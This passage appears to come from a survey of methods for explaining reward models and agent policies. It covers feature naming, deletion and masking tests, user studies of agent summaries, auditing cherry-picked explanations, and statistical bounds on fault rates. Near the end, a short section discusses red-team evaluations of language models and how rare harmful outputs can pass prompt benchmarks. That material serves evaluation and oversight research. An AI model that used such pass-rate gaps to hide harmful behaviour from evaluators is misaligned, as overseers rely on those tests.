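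To check names like these, Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether 200 test examples matched a feature's description, then correlated the judgements with the feature's actual activation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the description predicts the activation perfectly. They tested SARM, WIMHF (another autoencoder-based model), and their own design, in which a router weights 20 small scorers ("experts") based on the prompt. Training pushes the router to rely on few experts at a time and the experts to differ from one another.

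| Model | Accuracy on preferences | Correlation between name and activation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring layer | 83.5% | – |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.21 |
| Sparse experts | 83.8% | 0.38 |

Even a correlation of 0.38 means that the names account for only about 14% of the variation. The judge may cause part of the shortfall, but the way the examples were chosen is a likely cause too. Wang and colleagues name each expert from the 20 prompts that activate it most. This is better than picking examples by hand because the rule is clear, but it shows only one extreme. If a feature has an activation of 10 on 20 responses and 1 on another 5,000, the top 20 contribute less than 4% of its total effect on rewards. One expert was named "asks for technical advice, architectural design, or problem-solving in software engineering and IT", but its correlation was −0.19, so prompts that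 fitted the name tended to activate it less.

Another limit of naming experts is that a name describes the prompts an expert handles, not what it rewards. Knowing that an expert handles competition mathematics doesn't tell a reader whether it gives higher scores to correct answers or to long ones.

Zhang and colleagues took the SARM feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The rewards of safe responses to safety prompts rose, while other rewards hardly changed. Because the reward is a plain sum, these changes show where the feature is active across a whole benchmark, not just in a few passages. They don't show that "safety" is the right name, since the feature could instead respond to polite refusals. Adding and removing the named behaviour, as RewardExplainer does, would test the name more directly.

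Researchers can also select features after naming them. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to study safety in a reward model, and keeps only the features with the top relevance rating of 5. This filter would remove a feature that lowers the reward for safe answers but looks unrelated to safety.

Reward trees reduce the selection problem, while sparse autoencoders mostly move it to the choice of passages used to name each feature. A leaf's tests define exactly which steps belong to it, so a badly chosen example can't change what the leaf means, and every step in it has the same reward. An autoencoder feature has no such definition in words, so its name is a guess based on whichever passages someone looked at. Concept bottlenecks fall in between. Their names are chosen first, and anyone can measure how well a score matches its name on new labels, but the score may still carry information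 that the name doesn't cover.

Printing the measured correlation next to each name would at least help readers decide which names to believe. The correlations for Wang and colleagues' experts range from −0.19 to 0.62, and one of the two highest is for the expert that covers requests involving illegal, harmful or sexually explicit activities.

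## Testing whether the selected states matter and help people

Most of the selection rules described so far come with examples that look right. Zhang and Kashima object that a few examples can't show whether a rule finds the states that matter, and that user studies only show whether people can follow an explanation. In their removal test, they take an expert's recordings, delete the states a rule ranks highest, train a new agent to copy what is left, and measure how much worse it performs.

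### Deleting the top-ranked states

The test proceeds in rounds:

1. The rule gives every state-action pair in the expert data an importance score of zero or more. For Zhang and Kashima's own rule, this is the absolute weight of the state.
2. They delete the 10% of pairs with the highest scores.
3. They train an agent on the rest by behavioural cloning and measure its true return.
4. They delete the next 10% and train again, until 40% of the data is gone.

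The earlier and further the return falls as pairs are deleted, the better the rule. One baseline deletes pairs at random, and another deletes them by the absolute value of the learned reward. The recordings must come from an expert, because deleting a weak player's mistakes could improve the agent. The Atari recordings contain no expert play, so the test covers only the four simulated robots and not the states picked in BeamRider.

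Zhang and Kashima plot the results as curves and describe them as follows:

| Robot | Random deletion | Deletion by absolute reward | Deletion by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | No loss, even at 40% | Little effect | Significant drop after the first 10% |
| Walker2d | No loss, even at 40% | Little effect | Significant drop after the first 10% |
| Hopper | No loss, even at 40% | Effective only after 20% | Significant drop after the first 10% |
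| Ant | About 10% lower at 40% | Not described | Effective |

The third column follows the paper's text, but the caption under the curves contradicts that text. The caption says deletion by absolute reward was more effective than random deletion only on Halfcheetah and Walker2d, the two robots for which the text reports little effect. The paper doesn't resolve the contradiction.

### What a lost return measures

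The maze makes it easier to see what the test rewards. Take 100 expert runs, all A→B→C→F→G. They contain 400 state-action pairs, 100 for each of the squares A, B, C and F. Suppose the cloned agent copies the expert wherever it has data, picks a move at random where it has none, and has unlimited time. Deleting a quarter of the data then has these effects:

| Deleted pairs | What the clone does | Runs that reach the goal |
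|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | Copies the expert everywhere | 100% |
| All 100 at B | Sometimes steps back to A, then tries again | 100% |
| All 100 at C | Enters the dead end half the time | 50% |
| All 100 at F | Sometimes steps back to C, then tries again | 100% |

The test correctly identifies the junction, as the gap between the best and worst action did. But if the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the agent receives all of it on the step out of F, and deleting F only slows the clone down. A state can therefore account for the entire reward without affecting whether the clone succeeds.

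Zhang and Kashima suggest a similar explanation for why absolute reward did poorly. They argue that states with large rewards may show the task being completed rather than the decisions that led there. This explanation fits the maze better than it fits their robots, which have no finish line and earn reward for speed at every step.

They also take the harmless random deletions as confirmation that randomly chosen states are likely to be irrelevant, which doesn't follow because random deletion is harmless whenever the data are redundant, whether or not the deleted states matter. In the first row of the table, about 25 of the 100 deleted pairs come from the junction, the most important square in the maze, but the clone loses nothing because about 75 copies remain.

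The cloned agent never uses the reward model, so the removal test can't show what the reward model depends on. That is already known for Zhang and Kashima's model, because leaving a state out of a segment changes the predicted return by exactly the state's reward, R(s), whatever its weight. A test of which single states move the model's predictions most would therefore favour ranking by absolute reward, which according to their text did badly in the removal test. Good results in the removal test support the claim that the weights find states an imitator needs, but they are much weaker support for using those states to explain the reward.

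The test also has requirements that preference-based training often can't meet. It requires expert demonstrations, but people often use preferences because a task is hard to demonstrate, as with the simulated robot's backflip. It also requires the true reward to measure the loss. Developers could run the test on benchmark tasks and hope the result also holds for the system they want to explain, but they couldn't check whether it does.

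### Deleting stretches instead of scattered steps

Random deletion has another problem as a control. It removes scattered steps, whereas deleting the states with the largest weights probably removes whole stretches of a run, because Zhang and Kashima's smoothness penalty gives consecutive states similar weights. This argument is an inference from how the weights are trained, and Zhang and Kashima neither make it nor test it. When 10% of the data is deleted at random, a deleted step loses both its neighbours only about 1% of the time, and in a finely timed robot simulation the neighbours are nearly copies of it. The clone can easily fill a gap of one step, but it may fail if the data lack an entire phase of the stride. Deleting by weight could therefore do more damage than random deletion even if the weights marked arbitrary stretches.

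A fairer control would delete random blocks of the same lengths as the stretches deleted using the weights. One way is to shift all the weights in a run by the same random number of steps before ranking them, moving those pushed off the end to the start. The shifted weights are as large and almost as smooth as the originals, but they no longer match the states they were computed for. If deleting states by the original weights still does much more damage, smoothness alone can't explain the difference.

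Random blocks would not remove the problem completely. A weight depends only on the state, so similar states in different runs get similar weights and are removed together, while removing a random block leaves similar states in the other runs. Ranking the states with an untrained weighting network would control for this too, because such a network also tends to give similar states similar weights but has not been trained on preferences.

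Deletion by absolute reward is already a partial control of this kind, because the learned reward also depends only on the state. The contradiction between the text and the caption therefore affects how to interpret the weights' results. If the text is right, deleting similar states together did little harm on two robots, which suggests that the weights capture more than similarity. If the caption is right, it did some harm on those robots and may also explain part of the weights' apparent success there.

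### Removing parts of an image

The removal test resembles an older one for image classifiers. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which replaces the pixels that a method ranks as most important with an uninformative value, in both the training and test images, and then trains a new network. A large drop in accuracy is evidence that the method identified important pixels. ROAR retrains because the original network might fail just because it had never seen images altered in this way.

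*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) offers some evidence that smooth scores do well in such tests. On a set of small photographs, two methods with smooth importance maps slightly outperformed the paper's own method, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. This is a good reason to include a control for smoothness, though it doesn't prove that smooth scores have an unfair advantage, because smoothing can also improve a map by removing noise.

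The same experiment shows that redundancy can hide the effect of removing pixels. With three other methods, the new network lost no accuracy until more than 70% of the pixels were gone. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) suggests that a similar result in its own data occurred because combinations of the remaining variables can replace the ones removed. It also points out that ROAR measures which variables matter for a model's overall accuracy, not which ones account for a particular prediction.

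*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that the retrained network differs from the one that produced the importance scores, even though both have the same design. The two systems differ more in Zhang and Kashima's test, where the scores come from a reward model and the retrained system is a policy.

The two tests also differ in whether the retrained model is tested on familiar inputs. ROAR removes pixels from the test images too, so they resemble the images the new network was trained on. The cloned robot still enters the states that Zhang and Kashima deleted from its training data. Part of its drop in performance may therefore come from acting in unfamiliar situations, which is the problem that retraining was meant to solve for images.

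### Replacing the agent's actions

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains policies, not learned rewards. It leaves the trained agent unchanged and adds a second network, the mask, which takes each state as input and either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random one. Training encourages the mask to replace many actions while keeping the average return close to the original. The states where the mask lets the agent act count as important. Across ten games, the mask changed the agent's average return by about 5% on average and by 15% at most.

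To compare the mask with other ways of ranking steps, they used a fidelity test developed for an earlier method called EDGE:

1. Take the highest-ranked 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the steps in a recorded run.
2. Find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
3. Replay the run up to that stretch, make the agent act randomly until the stretch ends, and then let it finish the game normally.
4. Measure how far the final reward differs from the original.

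The score is

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the run. If ten random actions in a run of 100 steps change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.1), or 1.61. A single random action that changes it by 5% gets the same score. A high score can therefore mean a large effect or just a very short stretch.

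This test avoids comparing stretches with scattered steps, because it evaluates one stretch for every method. It also doesn't need an expert, since a change in either direction counts. But it can miss important steps, because a good and a bad decision in the same run may cancel out. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their method as a whole.

The mask had the highest fidelity in all ten games. Cheng and colleagues also attacked each agent at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The table shows how far the agent's win rate fell, in percentage points:

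| Game | StateMask | Best minus average action value | State value | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 85 | 36 | 0 | 63 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 36 | 29 | 15 | 3 |
| Connect 4 | 35 | 23 | 26 | 33 |
| DouDizhu | 30 | 25 | 19 | 0 |
| StarCraft II | 83 | 72 | 77 | 70 |

Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS and Huang and colleagues' critical states as the sources of the state-value method. This is misleading because both rank states by gaps between action values, not by how good the state is. The second column is much closer to what Huang and colleagues proposed. The action gap did fairly well in four of the five games, though in StarCraft II the results varied too much across three runs to tell the methods apart.

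The comparison favours the mask because it learned which actions it could randomise without changing the result, which is nearly what the fidelity test measures. For several games, Cheng and colleagues also had to approximate the action values, and errors in those values would worsen the action gap's results. It would have been useful to include a randomly placed stretch of the same length. *RICE* (2024), a later method, reports similar fidelity with much more efficient training.

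The masking test could be adapted to preference-based training by measuring d with the learned reward. It would then show which steps matter for collecting the reward the agent was trained on, without needing an expert or a true reward. It would still explain the agent's actions more directly than it explains the reward model.

Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shootout, with the important steps highlighted by each method. StateMask's highlighting best matched the intuition of 71% of them for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. Matching intuition is a doubtful goal, though, because an accurate explanation of an agent that has learned something wrong should look strange.

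### Choosing the better Pacman player

Amir and Amir tested whether people could tell which of two Pacman agents scored higher on average. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the scores hidden and chose which one should play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

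HIGHLIGHTS selects clips where the gaps between action values are large. In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and the first clips from the agent's play. In the second, 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that keeps the clips different from one another.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and an odds ratio compares these odds for two kinds of summary. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if half the choices were correct with the weaker summary:

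| Comparison | Odds ratio | 50% correct would become |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, first experiment | 2.38 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 3.06 | 75% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 | 84% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents | 4.2 | 81% |

Random clips were a much stronger baseline than the first clips. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. With the data from both experiments combined, it was better for every pair of agents. The variant was significantly better than ordinary HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

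The first clips misled some participants about the best agent. It took more risks early in the game, and they concluded that it would soon lose. Someone who watches an agent for only a few minutes is relying on the same kind of sample.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, participants were clearly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. In the other two comparisons, accuracy did not differ significantly, but confidence was significantly higher with random clips in one and with HIGHLIGHTS in the other. (The paper calls both the low-difficulty comparison, so one label must be wrong.) In the second experiment, participants again chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips without feeling more confident.

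Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. If so, asking people whether a summary was helpful can't replace testing what they learned from it. Participants tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful than random clips, but the preference was significant only for the best agent.

### Deciding when to take control

Huang and colleagues studied whether critical states help people decide how much to trust a policy. In their first study, 72 people judged a policy that played Pong. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had built by hand, with at most one error in each set. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games.

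Seeing the policy take a wrong action in a critical state significantly reduced trust on all three trust questions. Including a state where the choice of action doesn't matter, or omitting a critical state, did not significantly reduce trust. People who saw these subtler errors were slightly more willing to take control in critical situations, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11). Participants evidently noticed bad actions much more easily than a bad selection of states.

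Correct information didn't always reassure people either. Even after seeing the policy handle a similar critical situation correctly, almost half of the participants said they would take control.

In the second study, sixty people judged two policies that had actually been trained to drive a simulated car, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The policies crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640 respectively, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw ten random states, and the third watched a minute of driving.

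The group that saw critical states tended to trust the better policy more, but the differences in trust weren't statistically significant. However, it was the only group significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The published degrees of freedom imply that the analysis counted each person's seven answers about a policy as separate observations, so it may overstate the certainty.

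People who had seen critical states distinguished better between the policies, but they were also less willing to take control from *either* policy than people in the other two groups. They trusted the worse policy more than the other groups did, which could be dangerous for a supervisor who has to intervene when a car makes a mistake.

### Better clips or more explanation

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, varied the choice of clips separately from the explanation added to them. They divided 134 participants into four groups. Two groups saw random clips, and two saw clips selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV that uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps of the agent's decisions.

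Each agent had learned to play Pacman from a different hand-written reward. One earned the ordinary game score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and the third received a large penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants had to choose the better player from each pair of agents. They also had to name the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing them for wrong ones.

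| Average result | Random clips | Random clips and maps | Selected clips | Selected clips and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better player chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Points for naming objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction when naming objects, from 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row, so people learned little about the agents' ability from random clips alone. Selecting the clips significantly helped people choose the better player (p = 0.014) and name the objects (p = 0.008). With saliency maps, selection still helped people name the objects, but its effect on choosing the better player was no longer significant.

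Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve any of these measures. The result closest to significance was for choosing a player after seeing random clips (p = 0.062). Maps also seemed to help people who had seen selected clips describe the strategies in their own words, but this was not significant either (p = 0.088). These people more often noticed that the agents relied on what was close to Pacman.

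The maps may even have done harm. Huber and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. For naming objects from random clips, the p-value was 0.965, so a test for the opposite effect would have given roughly 0.035. They didn't plan to test for harm, and the result may be due to chance, but it fits the idea that a detailed explanation of an irrelevant moment can distract people.

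Participants named the objects that drive an agent's behaviour, which is close to working out its reward. But they did this by watching the agent act, and the true rewards were simple enough to write down, so the result doesn't show that the same clips would help people find faults in a reward model with thousands of parameters.

### Clips against written summaries

A language model can also summarise an agent in words, which leaves less for the viewer to infer from the clips. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a program describe 50 runs step by step and gave the descriptions to GPT-4 Turbo, which summarised the agent's behaviour. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door.

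The 192 participants included in the analysis first watched two minutes of an agent's full runs and then compared the two summaries. Most of them (75.5%) said the written one was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Each participant then saw one kind of summary and had to pick the agent it described from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary for any of the three agents. With about 96 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the strong preference for text didn't come with a similarly large gain in accuracy.

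Confidence did not match accuracy here either. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, people who had read the text were significantly more confident than those who had watched the video, but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the written summaries because they seemed to explain *why* the agent acted as it did. One praised the text because "it describes information that isn't visible in the video". But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries using only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons it gave were guesses from behaviour. Admoni and colleagues had six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning check the summaries. The students judged about 82% of the points correct, giving half credit for partial matches, but all those who checked the claim that an agent frequently looked for walls in its path rejected it.

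A false sentence in a text summary can describe something the agent never did, whereas a badly chosen clip shows real behavior but may give the wrong impression of what the agent usually does. Admoni and colleagues suggest illustrating each pattern in the text with a clip. That would again require selecting clips, and a clip chosen because it fits a sentence can't show how often the sentence is wrong.

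### Judging a reward learned from preferences

All of these user studies, like Sequeira and Gervasio's study of Frogger players, asked people to judge policies. Studies that ask people to judge a reward learned from preferences seem to be rare, and some that look relevant don't do this. *CRED* (2026) asked participants six preference questions for each robot task, then measured how closely the learned reward correlated with a known true reward. The participants didn't assess the learned reward themselves. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), people watched a robot trained on the learned reward and rated whether it did what they wanted. These ratings assess the robot's behaviour, which can be good even if the reward is faulty.

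*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) comes closest. It starts from the observation that a robot's questions reveal something about what it has already learned. If both movements in a question carry a dish at the same height, a person may conclude that the robot has settled on a height. The robot therefore chooses pairs of movements that serve both as training data about the person's preferences and as examples that show the person what it has learned.

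Choosing questions to inform the robot can conflict with choosing them to reveal its progress. In simulations, the simulated person learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen only to inform the robot than from random ones. When questions were chosen only to reveal its progress, the robot learned about as slowly as it did with random questions. Choosing questions for both purposes let the robot learn as fast as choosing them only to inform it, while still revealing its progress.

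The researchers then tested the combined method with ten people who taught a real robot arm. In one task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to put the cup at the front or back. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve combined questions, people recognised that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not the cup. When the questions were chosen only to inform the robot, the same people were unsure about all three. The differences were significant (p < 0.001).

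In another task, participants could stop teaching as soon as they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With the combined questions, people stopped after about six. With the purely informative questions, they answered all twelve and never chose to deploy the robot. The choice of pairs therefore affected people's decisions about deploying the robot as well as their opinions of it.

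This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from ten people and rewards with only a few named features. A neural reward model has no list of named features for people to check. The cup task also tested only a preference that the robot had failed to learn. A robot that had confidently learned the wrong cup would have stopped varying the cup in its questions. The participants would probably have noticed this mistake because they knew which cup they wanted, but mistakes are much harder to notice in features that nobody has thought to check.

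## Selective disclosure and what makes a selection credible

The methods and studies described so far assume that whoever picks the examples wants viewers to understand the agent. A company that sells a robot, or has to defend one after an accident, may prefer examples that make the robot look good. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define this kind of cherry-picking and test whether an auditor could catch it. They study classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans, rather than agents. For a loan decision, a counterfactual explanation is a change to the applicant's details that would have reversed the decision.

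### When an explanation counts as cherry-picked

The definition has three parts:

1. The admissible set contains every explanation that the provider's models and explanation methods can produce for the case. If a method uses random numbers, each random seed (the number that starts the random generator) counts as a separate method.
2. A utility function gives each explanation a number, such as minus the number of details it changes.
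3. A ranking sorts the explanations by utility and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

An explanation is cherry-picked if any other explanation in the set ranks above it. Motive is irrelevant, so a provider who shows the second-best explanation by mistake has also cherry-picked. The definition assumes that the provider chose a sound ranking without looking at the results.

In Hinns and colleagues' example, Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. He tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that identifying as male would have been enough. Bob says he prefers explanations with the fewest changes, and by that standard he should have shown her the gender explanation.

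Bob can hide the pick by choosing the ranking afterwards. In a second version of the example, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job, and five changes would each get her the loan:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Details changed | Rank by changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1st | 1.044 | 2nd |
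| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2nd | 1.500 | 4th |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3rd | 1.025 | 1st |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4th | 1.470 | 3rd |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5th | 1.803 | 5th |

The explanation with the fewest changes changes the applicant's gender. If Bob ranks by distance instead, explanation 3 comes first, and it doesn't change gender. To compute the distance, he rescales income and age to between 0 and 1 across the applicant and the five alternatives, counts a change of gender or job as 1, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Distance is a standard criterion, so an auditor who sees only this ranking has no obvious reason to object. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance.

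The result also depends on which alternatives are in the set. Without explanations 2 and 5, which rank last by distance, the highest age would be 32 instead of 35, so one extra year would count for more. The distance of explanation 3 would rise to 1.12, and the explanation involving gender would come first again.

### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access for an auditor. With full procedural access, the auditor gets the code, models, methods, seeds and stated utility. With partial access, the auditor gets only some of these. With explanation-only access, the auditor sees only the explanations.

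The test of full access used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. The classifier was a random forest, and the explanations came from DiCE, a program that swaps in values from other people's records until the decision changes. Running DiCE with ten seeds gave ten candidate explanations per person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

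Whether the auditor could catch this depended on the utility the provider claimed to use. When he claimed to rank by distance, checking ten people was enough to expose him, because some of his explanations weren't the closest available. When he claimed to rank by the number of changes, checking the same ten people revealed nothing, because many explanations tie on that measure and he could usually avoid the sensitive details without choosing an explanation that scored worse. Among the first 100 people, his explanation was worse than the best available for only eight. An auditor who drew ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

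For partial access, Hinns and colleagues tested whether cherry-picking would make explanations noticeably worse. They ran DiCE 200 times with different seeds, 100 of them with the sensitive details off limits, and averaged the number of changes over 500 people. They then compared each restricted run with the unrestricted run that used the same seeds. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first explanation that works, and a narrower search may help it avoid pointless changes.

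They describe cherry-picked explanations as statistically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, which seems too strong for this measure. The restricted run won a quarter of the pairs, and it would have won about half if the restriction made no difference. But an auditor normally sees one run rather than 100 pairs, and the choice of seed often changes the results more than the restriction does. Switching to another of DiCE's methods changes them even more.

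An auditor who sees only the explanations can prove almost nothing, because some model and explanation method could have produced any of them. One exception is when the provider claims to use a simple model. For example, suppose a provider claims to use a linear model of income and gender, but the explanations imply that being male helps applicants who earn less than €50,000 and hurts those who earn more. No such model could have produced those explanations, so the provider has misdescribed something.

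An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better explanation in the admissible set, but has to check the whole set to rule it out. Even with full access, the auditor can check only the set the provider discloses, and the provider may have tried other models, seeds or rankings and deleted the results. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection is extremely limited in practice, and that rules set in advance are a better safeguard than tests afterwards. Their experiments cover one dataset and one family of methods, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the problem of deleted attempts doesn't depend on those numbers.

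### Two accounts of the same car

The definition extends to the choice of states. The admissible set becomes all the selections someone could make from an agent's recorded behaviour, and the utility becomes an importance score. This extension is an argument by analogy, since Hinns and colleagues did not study agents or test any rule for selecting states.

Suppose a company trains a simulated car on people's choices between clips. The raters liked quick progress, and few of their clips included pedestrians, so the reward model hardly penalises the car for failing to give way. The company has five recorded moments and room for two clips. The table gives the car's own action values, with two of the action gaps described earlier:

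| Moment | Brake | Keep speed | Change lane | What the car does | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry stops ahead | 9 | −11 | 8 | Brakes | 20 | 1 |
| Cyclist swerves out | 6 | −9 | 7 | Changes lane | 16 | 1 |
| Pedestrian waits at a crossing | 2 | 8 | 1 | Keeps speed | 7 | 6 |
| Light turns amber | 3 | 7 | 2 | Keeps speed | 5 | 4 |
| Empty road | 5 | 6 | 6 | Keeps speed | 1 | 0 |

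Ranking the clips by the gap between the best and worst actions puts the lorry and the cyclist at the top, and the car looks like a careful driver. Ranking them by the gap between the best and second-best actions puts the pedestrian and the amber light at the top, and the car looks impatient and rather dangerous. Both scores are easy to defend, since the first picks out the moments when the car has the most to lose from a mistake, and the second picks out those when its best option is most clearly better than the others.

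The company would be cherry-picking if it had committed to the second score and then showed the lorry and the cyclist. It would be doing what Bob did with distance if it computed both scores and then announced the first. But an honest company that had used only the first score would publish the same two clips, because the faulty reward gives the car little reason to brake for the pedestrian, so the gap between best and worst at that moment is small. A viewer who sees only the clips can't tell whether the company was deceptive or made an honest mistake.

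Selections of states are in one way easier to check than counterfactuals, because a set of recorded states is finite, while a program that generates counterfactuals at random may always find a new one on the next run. A computer can quickly score all 45,000 states that Zhang and Kashima drew from each dataset. An auditor who has the recordings, the scoring code and the trained model can therefore confirm that the published clips rank first. The company can still choose what to record and how to score it.

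### What a credible selection must disclose

A company could make this car look careful in several ways, and each calls for a different disclosure.

A company could leave out the recordings from city streets, so the viewer needs to know the pool, meaning all the states that could have been selected. This includes knowing which version of the agent produced those states, how many runs there were, where the runs started, and which ones the company removed and why.

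The company could also compute several scores and publish the one that makes its car look best. To prevent this, it has to fix the selection rule before anyone sees the results, for example by depositing it with an auditor. The rule must cover ties, the length of the clips and how to avoid near-duplicates, because each of these is another choice the company could make in its own favor. Even then, developers who know their car can guess which score will make it look good, so it would be better if someone else chose the rule. Hinns and colleagues recommend that regulators agree on standard specifications for each field.

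The budget, or number of clips, also needs to be fixed in advance. When states are ranked by the gap between their best and worst actions, the one with the pedestrian comes third, so a three-clip summary would have included the failure to give way. A company that sees the ranking before setting the budget can leave that failure out by choosing two clips.

If any step is random, the company could try many seeds. If a fault appears in 90% of the summaries that a method produces with different seeds, a company that tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one summary without the fault. Hinns and colleagues suggest requiring providers to declare their seeds in advance or to combine the results of several. The auditor could also draw the seed after receiving the pool. For a learned reward, the seed used to train the reward model also matters, because two models can predict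 the same choices but rank the states differently.

Finally, the company should disclose the other rules, pools and seeds it tried, and ideally the states that ranked just below the cut. An auditor can check most of the other disclosures by rerunning the selection, but that won't reveal attempts the company deleted. The best protection is probably to give the auditor the whole pool and let them apply their own rules. If the auditor has the car's action values, computing the second score takes one subtraction per state.

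### Why selected states cannot show how often a fault occurs

Even a fully disclosed selection can't show how common a behaviour is. If a rule picks the top five moments from a pool of 100,000, and the car makes a certain mistake only in those five, every clip shows the mistake although its rate is 0.005%. The clips would also miss a mistake made in 5,000 moments, a rate of 5%, if those moments all ranked just below the top five.

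A random sample shown next to the selected clips can fill this gap. As in the earlier arithmetic for relevant transitions, n independent draws all miss a fault of rate p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, as long as n is above 30.

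With 100 random moments and no faults, the bound is 3%, or 2.95% without the approximation. Rarer faults can easily escape a sample of this size:

| True fault rate | Chance that 100 random draws show no fault |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

A fault that occurs in one of every 1,000 crossings would probably not appear in a sample of 100 crossings, but a fleet that meets 10,000 waiting pedestrians a day would fail to stop for about ten of them.

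The sample also has to come from the right situations. If a pedestrian is waiting in only 1% of all recorded moments, 100 random moments will contain about one such case on average, and more than a third of samples will contain none. A sample with no faults then puts the fault rate below 3% of all moments, but the car could fail to stop for every waiting pedestrian and still have a fault rate of only 1%. Someone worried about crossings should instead sample 100 moments when a pedestrian is waiting.

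*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models, using collections of prompts that test whether a model will produce harmful text. A model that does so 0.1% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a well-known collection. The largest collection the paper reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a model that passes them all could still produce harmful text 0.14% of the time.

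A language model can give a harmless response to a prompt once and a harmful one the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no observed failures may still have a substantial failure rate. One response to each of 100 random prompts therefore bounds the average failure rate over all prompts but reveals very little about any particular prompt.

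The bound assumes that the draws are independent. A hundred consecutive frames of one drive are close to a single observation, so it is safer to draw each moment from a different run. The bound also assumes that viewers would recognise any fault in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If viewers notice only half of the faults they are shown, the bound for 100 draws doubles to about 6%. Faults in a learned reward may be even harder to notice, because a viewer has to know what the reward should have been.

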